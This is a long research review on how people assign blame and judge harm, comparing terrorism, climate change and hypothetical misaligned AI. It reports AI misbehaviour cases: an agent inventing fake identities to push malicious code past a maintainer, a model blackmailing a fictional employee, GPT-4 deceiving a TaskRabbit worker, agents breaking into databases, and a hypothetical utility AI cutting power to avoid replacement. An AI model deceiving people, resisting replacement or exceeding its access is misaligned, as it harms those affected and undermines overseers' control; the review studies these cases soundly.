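Kurt Gray and colleagues think that people hold a mental template of wrongdoing, in which one mind intentionally makes another suffer. They call the pair a dyad. In *The Prototype Model of Blame*, Schein and Gray (2014) compare the template with how people recognise birds. Murder is a more typical wrong than an act with no obvious victim, just as a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. When about 100 people from various cultures had to name something morally wrong, 51 per cent named killing, rape or some other intentional injury, and 19 per cent named stealing.

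People fill in whichever part of the template is missing. When they see a wrongdoer, they assume there is a victim, and when they see undeserved suffering, they assume there is a wrongdoer. Schein and Gray compare this to seeing a panda in a pattern of black splotches, which happens without any desire to see one. Because their account doesn't require a wish to blame, it avoids most of the criticism of Alicke's.

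*The Theory of Dyadic Morality* (Schein and Gray, 2017) defines harm as requiring an intentional agent who causes damage, so an ice storm does damage but no harm. If ordinary people use the word in a similar way, then survey respondents who rate how much harm a blackout did are partly rating whether someone meant it. This is another reason to trust a dollar figure over a harm rating when testing whether intent inflates people's judgments of damage.

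There is stronger evidence that an intentional culprit makes people feel or perceive more suffering than that suffering makes people look for a culprit. In a study by Gray and Wegner, electric shocks of the same voltage hurt more when the person giving them seemed to do so on purpose. *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, which reports two replications with robots, found that people who saw someone harm a robot intentionally became more inclined to think it could feel pain.

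In *Blaming God for Our Pain*, Gray and Wegner (2010) used religion to study the opposite step, from suffering to a culprit. If people look for an agent behind their suffering and no human being fits, God is an obvious candidate. Gray and Wegner used each American state's score on a national health index as a measure of suffering and compared it with the share of residents who believed strongly in God. States with worse health had a larger share of strong believers. The result fits the theory, but it compares whole states, so it can't show that the people who suffered were the ones who believed. Strong belief in God also doesn't imply blaming God, since many believers turn to God for comfort. A laboratory study by Morewedge (2009) gives more direct evidence. People who received an unfair share of money in an economic game were more likely to perceive an intentional agent behind it.

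Schein and Gray also cite Hurricane Katrina, after which people blamed the federal emergency agency, President Bush and even a gay-pride parade scheduled for days later. Some of these examples support the theory better than others. The agency had a duty to respond, so the path model can explain why people blamed it. In a 2013 poll, some Americans blamed President Obama for the poor response, although he took office years after the storm. Dislike of a political opponent could explain that as well as any template could. The parade is the best example, because it had no duty to prevent a hurricane and no way to cause one.

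The case closest to AI may be a medieval one, in which a French court convicted and hanged a pig that had been found beside a dead child. The pig may have killed the child, so the court did not have to invent a cause, but it did treat an animal as a culprit. If a machine killed forty people, the public could treat the machine as a culprit too.

Dyadic theory has difficulty explaining why people in the path-model experiments, when they heard about a bad event, asked whether an agent had caused it. They would have no need to ask if they had already assumed one. Schein and Gray reply that such experiments encourage deliberate reasoning, and that the path model describes a jury better than it describes everyday life. The results with a two-second limit make that reply less convincing. Perhaps suffering makes people look for an agent more often than it makes them see one.

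### A villain in the machine, or nobody

If people do infer a culprit when none is apparent, they may still blame someone for a blackout that no human caused on purpose. The deaths would push them to see malice in the AI or in the company that built it. The third step in the argument about governments is that officials do not see a misaligned AI as intending harm. That step would then fail in the cases with the most deaths.

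Whom people blame would depend partly on how they saw the AI beforehand. Schein and Gray report that people blame someone less for a misdeed if that person once suffered, even if the suffering was unrelated, because victims don't seem like villains. Anyone who sees the engineers' plan to replace the utility's AI as mistreatment may find it harder to see the AI as the villain, and may blame the utility instead.

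Most people would accuse an AI company of carelessness rather than intent to harm, and harm magnification is the finding that people overestimate damage they believe was intentional. The public could therefore be furious with an AI developer over a blackout and still not overestimate the damage as they would if terrorists had caused it.

If people find no culprit, the path model predicts that they will blame no one, but it doesn't predict that they will be indifferent. They may still worry, and worry can also move a government to act. Concluding that concern would fall also requires assuming that worry is a weaker motive than blame, and none of the three accounts establishes that.

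Dyadic theory also suggests that timing matters, although its experiments do not test this. People supply a culprit in response to suffering, and a future AI disaster has no victims yet. Terrorists already exist, and someone who thinks about them can readily imagine the people they might kill. Before any disaster, then, a blackout caused by terrorists already has a familiar villain, while one caused by AI has neither a familiar villain nor a victim. The search for someone to blame might therefore do little to make officials prepare for a misaligned AI, even if it strongly shapes what they do after one has killed people.

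## Did a missing culprit make governments neglect climate change beside terrorism?

The best-developed argument that governments do more about threats with culprits compares terrorism with climate change in the United States. Friedman (2018) reports in *Priorities for Preventive Action* that the federal government was spending more than $100 billion a year on fighting terrorism, which killed about as many Americans as lightning and accidents with home appliances. Voters, meanwhile, put preventing climate change near the bottom of their priorities. The absence of villains in climate change probably explains some of the difference. But the two threats also differ in how suddenly they strike, what prevention costs and who benefits from it, and those differences seem to matter at least as much.

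### A threat without a moustache

In 2006 an editor at the Los Angeles Times asked the psychologist Daniel Gilbert why people weren't panicking about global warming if it was as dangerous as Al Gore said. Gilbert answered in an essay, which Random House's *It's The End Of The World As We Know It* (2006) reproduces. Human brains, the essay argues, evolved to respond to threats with four features, all of which terrorism has and global warming lacks:

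- Someone intends the harm.
- The threat offends people's moral feelings.
- The danger is present, not decades away.
- The change is abrupt enough to notice.

Gilbert's first explanation for the neglect of climate change was that nobody intends it. He joked that global warming "lacks a mustache". He argued that people worry more about anthrax, which kills almost nobody in a typical year, than about influenza, which kills 250,000 to 500,000, because they think constantly about what other people want and plan. He also thought few people would be able to name the date if lightning had brought two airliners down on a New York skyscraper, and that fighting climate change would be the United States' top priority if a brutal dictator had inflicted it on the country.

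The essay reports no experiments, and most of its examples can't isolate the effect of intention because terrorism has all four features. The lightning example isolates it better, since it removes the hijackers but keeps the suddenness and the wreckage. But it is a guess about how people would react, and many people can date the sinking of the Titanic even though nobody intended it.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the term "Goldstein effect" for the rise in public concern when a threat has a specific person to blame. The name comes from Emmanuel Goldstein, the supposed traitor in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* whose face the ruling party shows to citizens to keep them angry. People could blame Osama bin Laden for terrorism, but billions of people contribute to climate change by driving cars and heating their homes, without trying to warm the planet. Sunstein (2007), in *On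 the Divergent American Reactions to Terrorism and Climate Change*, counts outrage among the reasons why Americans supported strong measures against terrorism after 2001 and stayed relatively indifferent to climate change.

Ames and Fiske attribute heavy spending against murder and terrorism partly to how much damage people perceive. In the Association for Psychological Science release, they accept that politics and moral anger also contribute, and they name global warming and malnutrition as problems that may receive less money as a result.

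Being outraged by a harm is different from magnifying it, and may not be a mistake. An outraged official may know exactly how few people terrorists kill and still want to spend billions on stopping them, whereas an official who magnifies the harm overestimates the damage, and better figures might help. Ames and Fiske tested no policymakers, so their remark about budgets is an extrapolation from the laboratory.

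### The same dead birds

Risk researchers have also held a loss fixed and varied whether people or nature caused it, as in the water experiment. In four experiments reported in *Human and Nature‐Caused Hazards* (Siegrist and Sütterlin, 2014), people judged the same outcome, such as the number of birds killed by an oil spill, more negatively when humans had caused it. Participants' feelings about the situation fully mediated their judgments, though this mediation analysis has the same weakness as Ames and Fiske's.

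Siegrist and Sütterlin also gave people identical risk information about nuclear and solar power, and people judged nuclear power more harshly. Humans build both, and neither case involves anyone who intends harm. Dislike of a technology can therefore make the same facts look worse even without a culprit, and this may apply to AI, which some people dislike.

*Would you rather be injured by lightning or a downed power line?* (Rudski, Osei and colleagues, 2011) reports the most complete figures. The study asked 185 people, mostly students, to compare ten pairs of misfortunes, each pair matched for severity. The counts below show how many people thought each version was worse in five of the pairs.

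| Harm | Artificial cause | Natural cause | Artificial worse | Equal | Natural worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puncture wound | Stabbing | Dog bite | 132 | 36 | 14 |
| Thirty elderly people die | Carbon monoxide | Heat wave | 124 | 42 | 16 |
| Town evacuated | Power plant accident | Volcano | 111 | 54 | 16 |
| Electrical burns | Power line | Lightning | 40 | 84 | 61 |
| Lung cancer | Smoking | Genes | 28 | 74 | 83 |

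Thirty people die in both versions of the second story, yet 68 per cent of those who answered thought the carbon monoxide deaths were worse, even though nobody meant to poison anyone. The stabbing is the only case in the table with an attacker, and only a slightly larger majority, 73 per cent, thought it worse than the dog bite. The pairs differ in too many ways for a precise comparison, but human involvement seems to explain much of why people judged one harm worse than the other, even without intent. Some respondents may also have taken "worse" to mean more wrong or more avoidable.

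Lung cancer showed the opposite pattern. Rudski and colleagues put the same pairs to a second group of 91 people, and nearly all of them thought the smoker's cancer owed more to the victim's own choice. Yet those more outraged by the genetic cancer outnumbered those more outraged by the smoker's two to one. A human cause can make a harm seem less serious when the person who causes it is also the one who suffers.

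Rudski and colleagues still found a preference for natural hazards after accounting for responsibility and outrage, although the test was weak because it used only ten scenarios. People may be lenient towards nature as well as harsh on wrongdoers. *The lasting effect of the Romantic view of nature* similarly proposes that people who see nature in a Romantic light may forgive it for damage they would not forgive a factory for causing. If so, part of the difference in how people judge human and natural hazards has nothing to do with blame.

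In the most useful experiment for the climate comparison, Brown, Peterson and colleagues (2005, *The judged seriousness of an environmental loss*) asked people to judge losses such as a herd of elk or a large stand of trees, each attributed to one of four causes: illegal behaviour, carelessness, economic and population growth, or a natural event. People thought the losses most serious when they were caused by crime or carelessness, slightly less serious when caused by growth, and much less serious when caused by nature. These answers do not look random, because an earlier paper, *Judged seriousness of environmental losses*, found most people's rankings internally consistent.

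This is a problem for the argument about missing culprits. Economic growth is a very diffuse cause, with no villain and no intent, and it also drives much of climate change. If people judged climate damage as they judged the elk, they would find it nearly as serious as damage from a crime. Only those who think of a flood or a heat wave as ordinary weather would discount the damage. Doubt about whether humans are changing the climate could therefore lower concern more than the lack of a villain does.

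Human causes don't always attract more money, either. Vanderbilt Law School's *Study by W. Kip Viscusi looks at values assigned to fatalities* describes a nationally representative study in which Americans valued preventing a death from terrorism almost twice as highly as preventing one from a natural disaster. They valued preventing a traffic death about as highly as a terrorism death, although drivers rarely intend to kill. Traffic poses a greater personal risk, which may have raised the value of preventing traffic deaths and hidden a premium for terrorism. Still, the nearly twofold gap between terrorism and natural disasters is small compared with the difference in spending.

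A human cause can make people less willing to donate to disaster victims, rather than more. In *Donating to disaster victims*, Zagefka, Noor and colleagues gave 76 people one of two accounts of a flood on a fictitious island. One account blamed badly built dams, and the other blamed an unusually intense storm. Jarrett (2011), in *Why are we less willing to help the victims of man-made disaster?*, explains that people were more willing to give when the storm was to blame. They tended to see victims of man-made disasters as more responsible for their plight and less active in helping themselves. The study concerned relief rather than prevention, and bad construction rather than terrorism, but it shows that a human cause does not always increase willingness to spend.

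### Terrorism before September 2001

In Sunstein's article, the missing culprit is only part of the explanation. The main part is that Americans made a rough, intuitive comparison of costs and benefits. They believed that aggressive action against terrorism would make them much safer soon at an acceptable cost, while aggressive action on climate change would do little for Americans in the near future, and they weren't willing to pay much for it.

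Besides outrage, several habits of thought influenced that comparison. People judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall an example (the availability heuristic), and everyone could recall the collapsing towers. They also tend to fix on how terrible an outcome would be and ignore how improbable it is (probability neglect). And they give too little weight to the distant future. A traveller who puts up with airport security expects to be safer on the next flight, whereas someone who pays more for petrol to limit warming mostly helps people who live abroad or aren't born yet.

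Cost alone can't explain the contrast. Sunstein points out that the Iraq War cost the United States more than it had expected to pay under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on cutting emissions. But Americans might also have rejected the war if they had known its full cost in advance.

Sunstein also provides the strongest evidence against the simple version of the Goldstein effect. In the year before the September 2001 attacks, 0 per cent of Americans named terrorism as the country's leading problem, even though it already had identifiable culprits. Bombers had attacked the World Trade Center in 1993, and al-Qaeda had blown up two American embassies in East Africa in 1998. Bin Laden had declared his intention to kill Americans and was on the FBI's list of most wanted fugitives.

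So a culprit was not enough without a sufficiently shocking event. Once such an event happened, the culprit may still have amplified the response, which is what Gilbert claims with his lightning strike example. The September 2001 attacks alone can't show whether it did, because we can't observe how governments would have responded to the same destruction without hijackers. Governments closed schools and borders in 2020 because of a virus, so an event without a culprit can also produce a drastic response.

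Preventing a slow harm doesn't seem to require an intentional culprit either. In 1987 the United States signed a treaty to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, though nobody was destroying it on purpose. Sunstein thought that Americans would support significant steps on the climate under either of two conditions, neither of which involves a culprit. The steps would have to seem cheap enough, or new information, perhaps from a salient incident, would have to show that Americans had much to gain fairly soon.

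### A hundred ways to die

Gilbert and Sunstein compared two threats, too few to separate the causes. Friedman used 100, including all 69 that had killed at least 1,000 Americans in 2015. In an online survey, 3,000 Americans saw random pairs of risks and judged which killed more people, which was more unfair to its victims, which the government had more responsibility to reduce, and which deserved more federal money. Each risk's score was the share of its comparisons in which respondents chose it.

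People were fairly good at ranking risks by deadliness, with a correlation of 0.82 between perceived and actual mortality. They put terrorism third for spending but only 51st for deadliness, near bicycle accidents and tornadoes. They saw only child abuse as more unfair to its victims than terrorism, and only nuclear war as more clearly the government's responsibility.

Even 51st was too high, because terrorism was not among the 69 risks that killed at least 1,000 people, so its true rank was 70th or lower. Harm magnification would predict this overestimate, but tornadoes, which also kill far fewer than 1,000 Americans in a typical year, ranked about as high even though no one is to blame for them. In any case, the mistake is too small to explain the spending. Friedman argues that a voter who believed terrorists killed 10,000 Americans a year would be wildly wrong but should still expect more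 deaths from falls, which kill 33,000.

Beliefs about harm did little to predict what people wanted the government to pay for. Other things equal, a risk that won ten percentage points more of its comparisons on unfairness won about four points more on spending priority. The same increase on government responsibility predicted a gain of about three points, and on harm about one. The rankings hardly changed when the question was where to spend an extra billion dollars, so people did not rank terrorism highly merely because they thought large sums were needed to keep it rare.

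Culprits may still matter here because they can make a risk seem unfair. In a follow-up survey of 500 people, respondents explained their judgments of unfairness partly by whether someone had deliberately inflicted the risk, along with how much control the victims had and how much they suffered. This looks more like the outrage Sunstein describes than the magnified perception of damage Ames and Fiske describe. The survey shows only correlations, and Friedman acknowledges that people may cite unfairness to justify spending they want for other reasons.

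Some of the rankings don't fit the culprit theory. Cancer and heart disease came first and second for spending, and air pollution, which like greenhouse gases comes from many diffuse sources such as industry and traffic, came sixth. War, which always involves an enemy, came 24th, below diabetes. Democrats ranked climate change sixth and Republicans ranked it 69th, a gap about five times as wide as the average difference between the parties. Both parties were judging the same threat, so its lack of a culprit can't explain the gap. A defender of the theory could reply that many Democrats do see oil companies as the culprit, but they may blame the companies because they already care about the climate.

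### Between a terrorist and the climate

A misaligned AI resembles climate change in that no human wants the harm, but in other respects it is closer to terrorism. The utility's AI in the blackout story is a single system that cut the power at a particular moment, for a reason engineers could describe. Investigators could identify it and the company that trained it, whereas nobody can trace a heat wave to a particular car.

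Two of Gilbert's other three features also fit AI better than they fit the climate. Harm from AI can be abrupt, as in a blackout. AI systems also change over months, while the climate changes over decades, so an official could expect to be in office when the harm from AI arrives. The third feature, moral feeling, does not fit AI better, because few people have a settled moral rule about what a machine may do to avoid being replaced.

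We also shouldn't expect the gap between AI misuse and misalignment to be as wide as the gap between terrorism and climate change. Preventing either AI harm means dealing with the same technology and many of the same companies, and would benefit roughly the same people at roughly the same time. These similarities weaken most of Sunstein's rival explanations but don't eliminate them. Misuse is still easier to imagine, because terrorist attacks are familiar. It may also cost a company less to refuse dangerous requests from users than to hold back a profitable model until someone understands its aims. An official who neglected misalignment for either reason would look the same as one who neglected it because it has no human culprit.

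The elk experiment suggests that having a villain matters less than what people see as the cause when there isn't one. If officials regard the utility's AI as the product of a careless company, or of an industry growing too fast, Brown and colleagues' results imply that its damage will seem almost as serious as a criminal's. The damage would seem much less serious only if officials classed it with natural harms such as storms, which they shouldn't do because an AI is artificial. All this assumes that officials judge deaths in a blackout as members of the public judge the loss of animals and trees, which nobody has shown.

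On Friedman's evidence, people would probably be fairly willing to spend public money on protection against a misaligned AI. People freezing in the dark did not choose the risk and could not have protected themselves without the government's help, and respondents gave both as reasons for concern. The only doubt is whether the harm would count as deliberate. Friedman lists artificial intelligence among the issues on which campaigners assume that voters would care more if they understood the possible damage. The survey gives campaigners reason to doubt that assumption, and they might persuade more people by arguing that the victims would have had no say.

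The 0 per cent figure is also a reason for concern about AI misuse. Al-Qaeda's intentions were public for years before most Americans gave terrorism much thought, so officials may not prepare for people who would like to attack a power grid with an AI model, even though such people exist. Before any large attack, officials could neglect both terrorists who use AI and misaligned AI systems.

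## Do people see intentions in AI systems?

People see some intention in what AI systems do, but usually less than when a person does the same thing. The more an AI seems able to plan and act for itself, the more people judge it as they would a human. But most studies measure how intentional people think an action was, not whether they think the AI meant harm, and the best-known ones took place before most people had used a chatbot.

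### Outcomes for machines, intentions for people

In *How Humans Judge Machines*, Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021) compared judgments of people and machines in more than eighty experiments with 5,904 Americans. Each experiment used one scenario, such as an excavator digging up a hidden grave or a car swerving to avoid a falling tree and crashing. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to read a version in which either a person or a machine acted. Participants rated how harmful, intentional and wrong the action was, on scales that the researchers converted to run from 0 to 1.

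The researchers concluded that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. In the simplest version of this model, the wrongness of a person's action is its harm multiplied by its perceived intention, while the wrongness of a machine's action depends on harm alone. Suppose people rate the harm of the three-day blackout at 0.9, and the intention behind it at 0.1 if it was an accident and 0.9 if it was deliberate. A person's action would score 0.09 if accidental and 0.81 if deliberate. A machine's would score 0.9 in both cases, so people would judge it no less harshly for an accident than for a deliberate act.

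The equation that Hidalgo and colleagues fitted to their data is less tidy:

wrongness = *a* × harm + *b* × intention + *c* × (harm × intention)

In one version of the analysis, *a*, *b* and *c* are 0.345, −0.168 and 0.303 for machines, and 0.182, −0.163 and 0.513 for people. With these figures, changing the blackout from an accident to a deliberate act raises its predicted wrongness by 0.24 for a person and 0.08 for a machine. Intention therefore counts for machines, though only about a third as much as for people. Hidalgo goes too far in Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* when he describes intent as "irrelevant" to how people judge machines. Harm also matters for people, and on its own it explained more than 40 per cent of the variation in wrongness for both people and machines.

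Participants judged machines more harshly than people for accidents, especially when someone got hurt. They even saw slightly more intention in a self-driving car that crashed while avoiding a tree than in a human driver who did the same. Hidalgo and colleagues suggest that people see a driver's crash as bad luck and a machine's crash as an error. More generally, participants saw people's actions as either very intentional or hardly intentional, and machines' actions as somewhere in between. They judged people more harshly than machines in most stories about unfair treatment, such as biased hiring.

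The ratings of harm matter most for the argument about officials, because they come closest to measuring perceived severity. Participants rated the same action as more harmful when a machine did it in several stories about accidents, but as slightly more harmful when a person did it in the stories about bias. So people don't automatically see a harm as smaller when no human caused it. However, none of these stories involved terrorists, and the harm ratings may partly reflect how wrong participants thought the action was.

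Another weakness of the model is that it treats the ratings of harm and intention as if they did not depend on who had acted, although they plainly did. Hidalgo and colleagues call this a "heroic assumption" and offer the equation as a rough description. The book also appeared before ChatGPT, when few participants had used a machine that could hold a conversation or write out a plan.

### Giving a machine a mind

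In psychology, mind perception is the extent to which people see something as having agency (the ability to plan and act) and experience (the ability to feel). People typically see adults as having a lot of both, and machines as having moderate agency and little experience. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo, 2022) tested whether these perceptions explain why people judge the two differently.

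Researchers recruited 719 people in the United Kingdom and kept 625 valid responses. Everyone read the same nine stories about "Alice", who plagiarises song lyrics, gives women smaller pay rises or causes a collision while directing traffic. Alice was human for about a fifth of participants and a machine for the rest. The researchers changed a few words in the machine's description to give it high or low agency and high or low experience.

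Extra agency reliably changed how people judged the machine, but extra experience did not. The table applies the fitted equations, in which H is harm and I is intention, to a blackout with a harm rating of 0.9.

| Who acted | Fitted equation for wrongness | Accident (I = 0.1) | Deliberate act (I = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.161 + 0.204H + 0.372I + 0.226HI | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| High-agency machine | 0.198 + 0.215H + 0.222I + 0.310HI | 0.44 | 0.84 |
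| Low-agency machine | 0.198 + 0.380H + 0.222I | 0.56 | 0.74 |

The equations for machines and people predict that people will judge the low-agency machine more harshly than a person for the accident and more leniently for the deliberate act. Both differences nearly disappear for the high-agency machine. Across all combinations of harm and intention, the average gap between the two equations shrinks from 0.068 to 0.030 when agency is high.

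The deliberate column is partly guesswork. Half of the intention ratings were 0.2 or lower, and none of the nine stories was about someone who set out to hurt people. Zhang and colleagues also simplified their equations by dropping terms that were not statistically significant in both versions of their analysis. With those terms restored, agency makes intention count for more only when harm is above about 0.4 in one version and 0.8 in the other. A blackout that kills forty people would probably pass either threshold, but a minor outage might not.

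If the result holds, an official who sees the utility's AI as a capable planner and thinks it caused a blackout intentionally would judge that act nearly as wrong as a terrorist causing one. The official might still judge the damage differently.

### More mind, more blame

In the first of three studies in *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024), 180 people read stories based on real incidents, such as a photo service that labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. They divided 100 per cent of the responsibility among four parties, on average giving the AI 8 per cent, the programmer 40, the company 35 and the government 17. Each additional point of perceived mind in the AI, on a seven-point scale, was associated with 3.8 percentage points more responsibility for the AI and 3 fewer for the company.

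Those results are only correlations, so the second study varied the AI's description. One group read about an algorithm that decided who got COVID-19 vaccines first or censored important news. For another group, the AI had a name and hobbies, and in the vaccine story it was described as a tall 30-year-old man who had a dog and liked *Star Wars*. The 163 participants saw more mind in the humanised AI and blamed it more, at 3.03 out of 7 compared with 2.36 for the algorithm. This time participants could blame each party as much as they liked, and those who read about the humanised AI did not blame the company any less.

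In the third study, 101 people read about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. Calling the AI Tony and saying that he played the guitar and could make intentional decisions raised its share of responsibility from 6 to 10 per cent and lowered the company's from 29 to 23. The shares again had to total 100, so any increase for Tony had to reduce someone else's share. Joo used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect in only one direction. Both results were narrowly statistically significant, but neither would have been under the more usual two-tailed test.

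The evidence is fairly consistent that people blame an AI more when they see a mind in it, but there is only weak evidence that this protects the company from blame. Even Tony received less blame than any human party except the government, which received about as much as Tony. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* describes a similar effect with robots. In an experiment by Kim and Hinds, people gave a robot more blame or credit when it behaved autonomously, even though this behaviour did not directly contribute to the task.

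Joo also asked participants how much harm the event had done. In the third study, people who read about Tony did not rate the harm significantly differently from people who read about a nameless algorithm. In the second, participants felt no more threatened by the humanised AI. This is close to a direct test of whether damage seems greater when an AI looks more like a culprit, and it found no sign of that effect. However, the sample was small, and results for a guitar-playing video filter are weak evidence about a system that attacks a power grid.

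Many people resist seeing intention in an AI. In *How Do People Judge the Immorality of Artificial Intelligence Versus Humans*, Wilson, Stefanik and Shank (2022) took wrongs that people had seen AIs commit and wrote nearly identical stories about humans. Participants judged the humans' actions more wrong and more intentional, and blamed the humans more. When they explained their answers, they often said that the AI was only programmed. Showing participants both versions of a story made no significant difference, so comparing the terrorist's blackout with the AI's may not lead officials to judge them more consistently.

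### Have chatbots and agents changed this?

Joo collected the data in early 2022, so all of these experiments came before ChatGPT or around the time of its release. More recent work shows that people do attribute mental states to chatbots, but few of these studies examine harmful intentions. *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (2025) studied people's brain responses to ironic remarks they thought came from an AI. The responses suggest that people only partly take an intentional stance towards AI, which means explaining its behaviour by beliefs and desires. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that the mental capacities people see in a chatbot depend on how it is introduced to them.

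*Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, by Myers and Everett, reports nine studies with 3,895 participants. People tended to assume that a more intelligent AI would also be more moral, and they credited it with moral motives as well as an understanding of morality. In two of the studies, participants first rated an AI comparable to current models. After reading that a breakthrough had made it much more intelligent, they rated it as both more moral and more dangerous.

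Those two reactions show that people can see an AI as more dangerous without seeing it as malicious. An official who reasons this way might worry about a powerful AI while trusting its motives. Many AI safety researchers think that trust would be a mistake, because they accept the orthogonality thesis, the view that an AI can have almost any level of intelligence together with almost any goal. Today's more capable models often agree better with people's moral judgments, but Myers and Everett attribute most of this to deliberate safety training.

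Carro and Lagnado found in 2026 that people readily blame an AI that chooses criminal means to achieve an innocent goal. Their study measured blame, causation and foresight, but not whether participants thought the AI meant any harm. No one appears to have published an experiment in which members of the public judged whether a present-day AI agent that caused serious damage intended that damage.

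### What "scheming" describes

Researchers and journalists now routinely describe AI systems with words that imply intentions, such as when a system "schemes", "blackmails" an engineer or "goes rogue". Such words could make an AI seem like a culprit. Whether people should see it as one depends partly on whether the words are accurate.

As a technical term, "scheming" means pursuing misaligned goals covertly and strategically. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) criticise how researchers study scheming, but they give three reasons to think that an AI could do it. Developers often specify their aims imperfectly, so training can teach a system to pursue something else. Models learn from text that is full of human plots to deceive people and gain power. And AI agents already set their own intermediate goals, as when a coding agent decides to download a software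 library.

An incident from 2026 strengthens the case. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that an agent had tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. *'Going rogue'* (Ahmed, 2026) recounts that the agent invented online identities and used them to press the project's human maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. The institute said it had never before seen autonomy and deception so clearly in the real world "without specific prompting".

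Those fake identities are hard to explain without mentioning a goal, because they make sense only as a means of getting the code approved. Describing the agent in terms of goals also helps the maintainer predict what it will do, since it suggests that an agent that fails one way may try another. "Deception" is therefore a fair description of the behaviour, even if the agent felt nothing.

Having a goal does not imply malice, however. An agent may deceive someone merely to finish a task, just as the utility's AI cut the power to stay in service. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns against inferring that a model has intentions because it invites such descriptions. On that view, the descriptions establish at most "as-if" agency.

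### The case against calling an AI rogue

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the institute that later reported the fake identities, compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and researchers took this as evidence of real language. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

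Summerfield and colleagues see a similar problem in an experiment in which an AI model blackmailed a fictional employee after learning of the employee's affair from an email. Its designers had put the model under strong pressure and ruled out other ways for it to reach its goal. The result shows that the model can produce blackmail, but it is weak evidence of how often the model would do so elsewhere.

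Retellings can also leave out what people contributed. In a popular story, OpenAI's GPT-4 hired a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a test meant to keep out bots. The story leaves out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. Press reports often add references to Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, and officials who associate the danger with a film may dismiss it more easily.

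Critics object most often to the word "rogue". Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls it an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suits clickbait headlines, and Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* advises journalists not to exaggerate the humanity of machines. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told the BBC that such language is risky. He said the agents in a case involving Anthropic "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do".

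Others think the word "rogue" excuses the companies. Higgins (2026), in *There are no "rogue" AI agents*, argues that OpenAI's agents broke into outside databases because nobody had restricted them from doing so. Brookings similarly argues that saying a system "decided" something makes responsibility look more ambiguous than saying a company configured, tested and deployed it. Tech Policy Press cites a *Newsweek* headline in which Elon Musk's chatbot Grok "apologizes" for generating a sexual image of young girls.

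The critics are right to object to "rogue", which implies that a system has escaped proper control, when there may have been little control to begin with. But Higgins goes too far in saying that AI cannot take independent actions; the agent with the fake identities is a clear counterexample. Seth's point about instructions doesn't cover that incident either, since instructions may explain an agent's goal but not the means it chose. "Malfunction" is not neutral, because it suggests a broken part, and a misaligned system may be working just as its training shaped it.

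### Does the wording change what people think?

Both sides of this dispute assume that words influence readers, but experiments so far have found little effect. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators (2025)* gave 122 American students a story about "Dr. A.I.", a chatbot whose dangerous advice killed one person. In one version, the chatbot "made an error when it recommended" a home cure. In the other, the recommendation "was generated" by the chatbot. Average ratings of the chatbot's responsibility were almost identical, at 49.9 and 49.1 out of 100.

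The researchers did find an effect once they took experience into account. Students who knew little about AI held the chatbot more responsible when the story made it the agent, whereas students who knew more did not. In the same analysis, this wording also reduced the company's responsibility, although the company's average rating was slightly higher with it, at 72 compared with 69. These effects appeared only in a more complicated analysis of 122 students, so they need repeating before anyone relies on them.

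Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, ran a larger test with 815 Americans. Participants answered similar questions about AI before and after reading several pages about either chatbots or recommendation systems. Some read that nobody fully understands how AI models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

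The combined results favoured little or no effect of wording on 12 of 13 measures, including how much responsibility people gave the AI, the developer and the user, and how much they feared losing control of AI. For the chatbot texts alone, the results on the AI's responsibility and on fear of losing control were inconclusive.

A separate group of 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterward, they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing, so a single reading session can change people's minds. Hou and colleagues suggest that a text's substance may matter more than its style, though they don't rule out a gradual effect from years of headlines.

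Neither experiment settles the argument about the words "rogue", "scheming" and "blackmail", because Hou and colleagues reworded neutral explainers and Dr. A.I. was trying to help. Using "blackmail" for what a machine does implies a crime, while a verb such as "think" implies only a mind. A better test would give everyone the same list of blackout costs, tell half of them that the AI went rogue and half that it malfunctioned, and ask for the total. Until someone runs this test, the best guess is that an official's view depends more on the actions described in a briefing, such as inventing identities to get past a human reviewer, than on whether the word "rogue" appears in it.

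## Is a misaligned AI blamed as much as a person who misuses one?

People blame a misaligned AI heavily, but less than they blame a person who commits the same crime. The best evidence comes from Carro and Lagnado's five experiments on an AI that hacks bank accounts. When the AI itself chose to hack, participants blamed it more than its user, but about 20 points less, on a 100-point scale, than a human who made the same choice. When the story included a careless developer, they blamed the developer more than the AI.

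### One theft, three levels of agency

In the basic story, an AI system that millions of people use breaks into hundreds of accounts at Zonda National Bank, and the bank and its clients lose millions of dollars. Just before the theft, the AI had been talking to a user named Henry. In the second experiment, about 160 people each read one of three versions, which differ in how much the AI decides for itself:

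- **Low agency:** Henry tells the AI to make money by infiltrating the bank's accounts. This is misuse.
- **Medium agency:** Henry asks the AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides that hacking is the best way.
- **High agency:** Henry gives no instruction. He mentions that he hopes to fund a political campaign, and the AI, which has come to value influence, starts seeking money and hacks the bank.

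The medium and high versions are both cases of misalignment. In all three versions, Henry's motive is to get money for a campaign.

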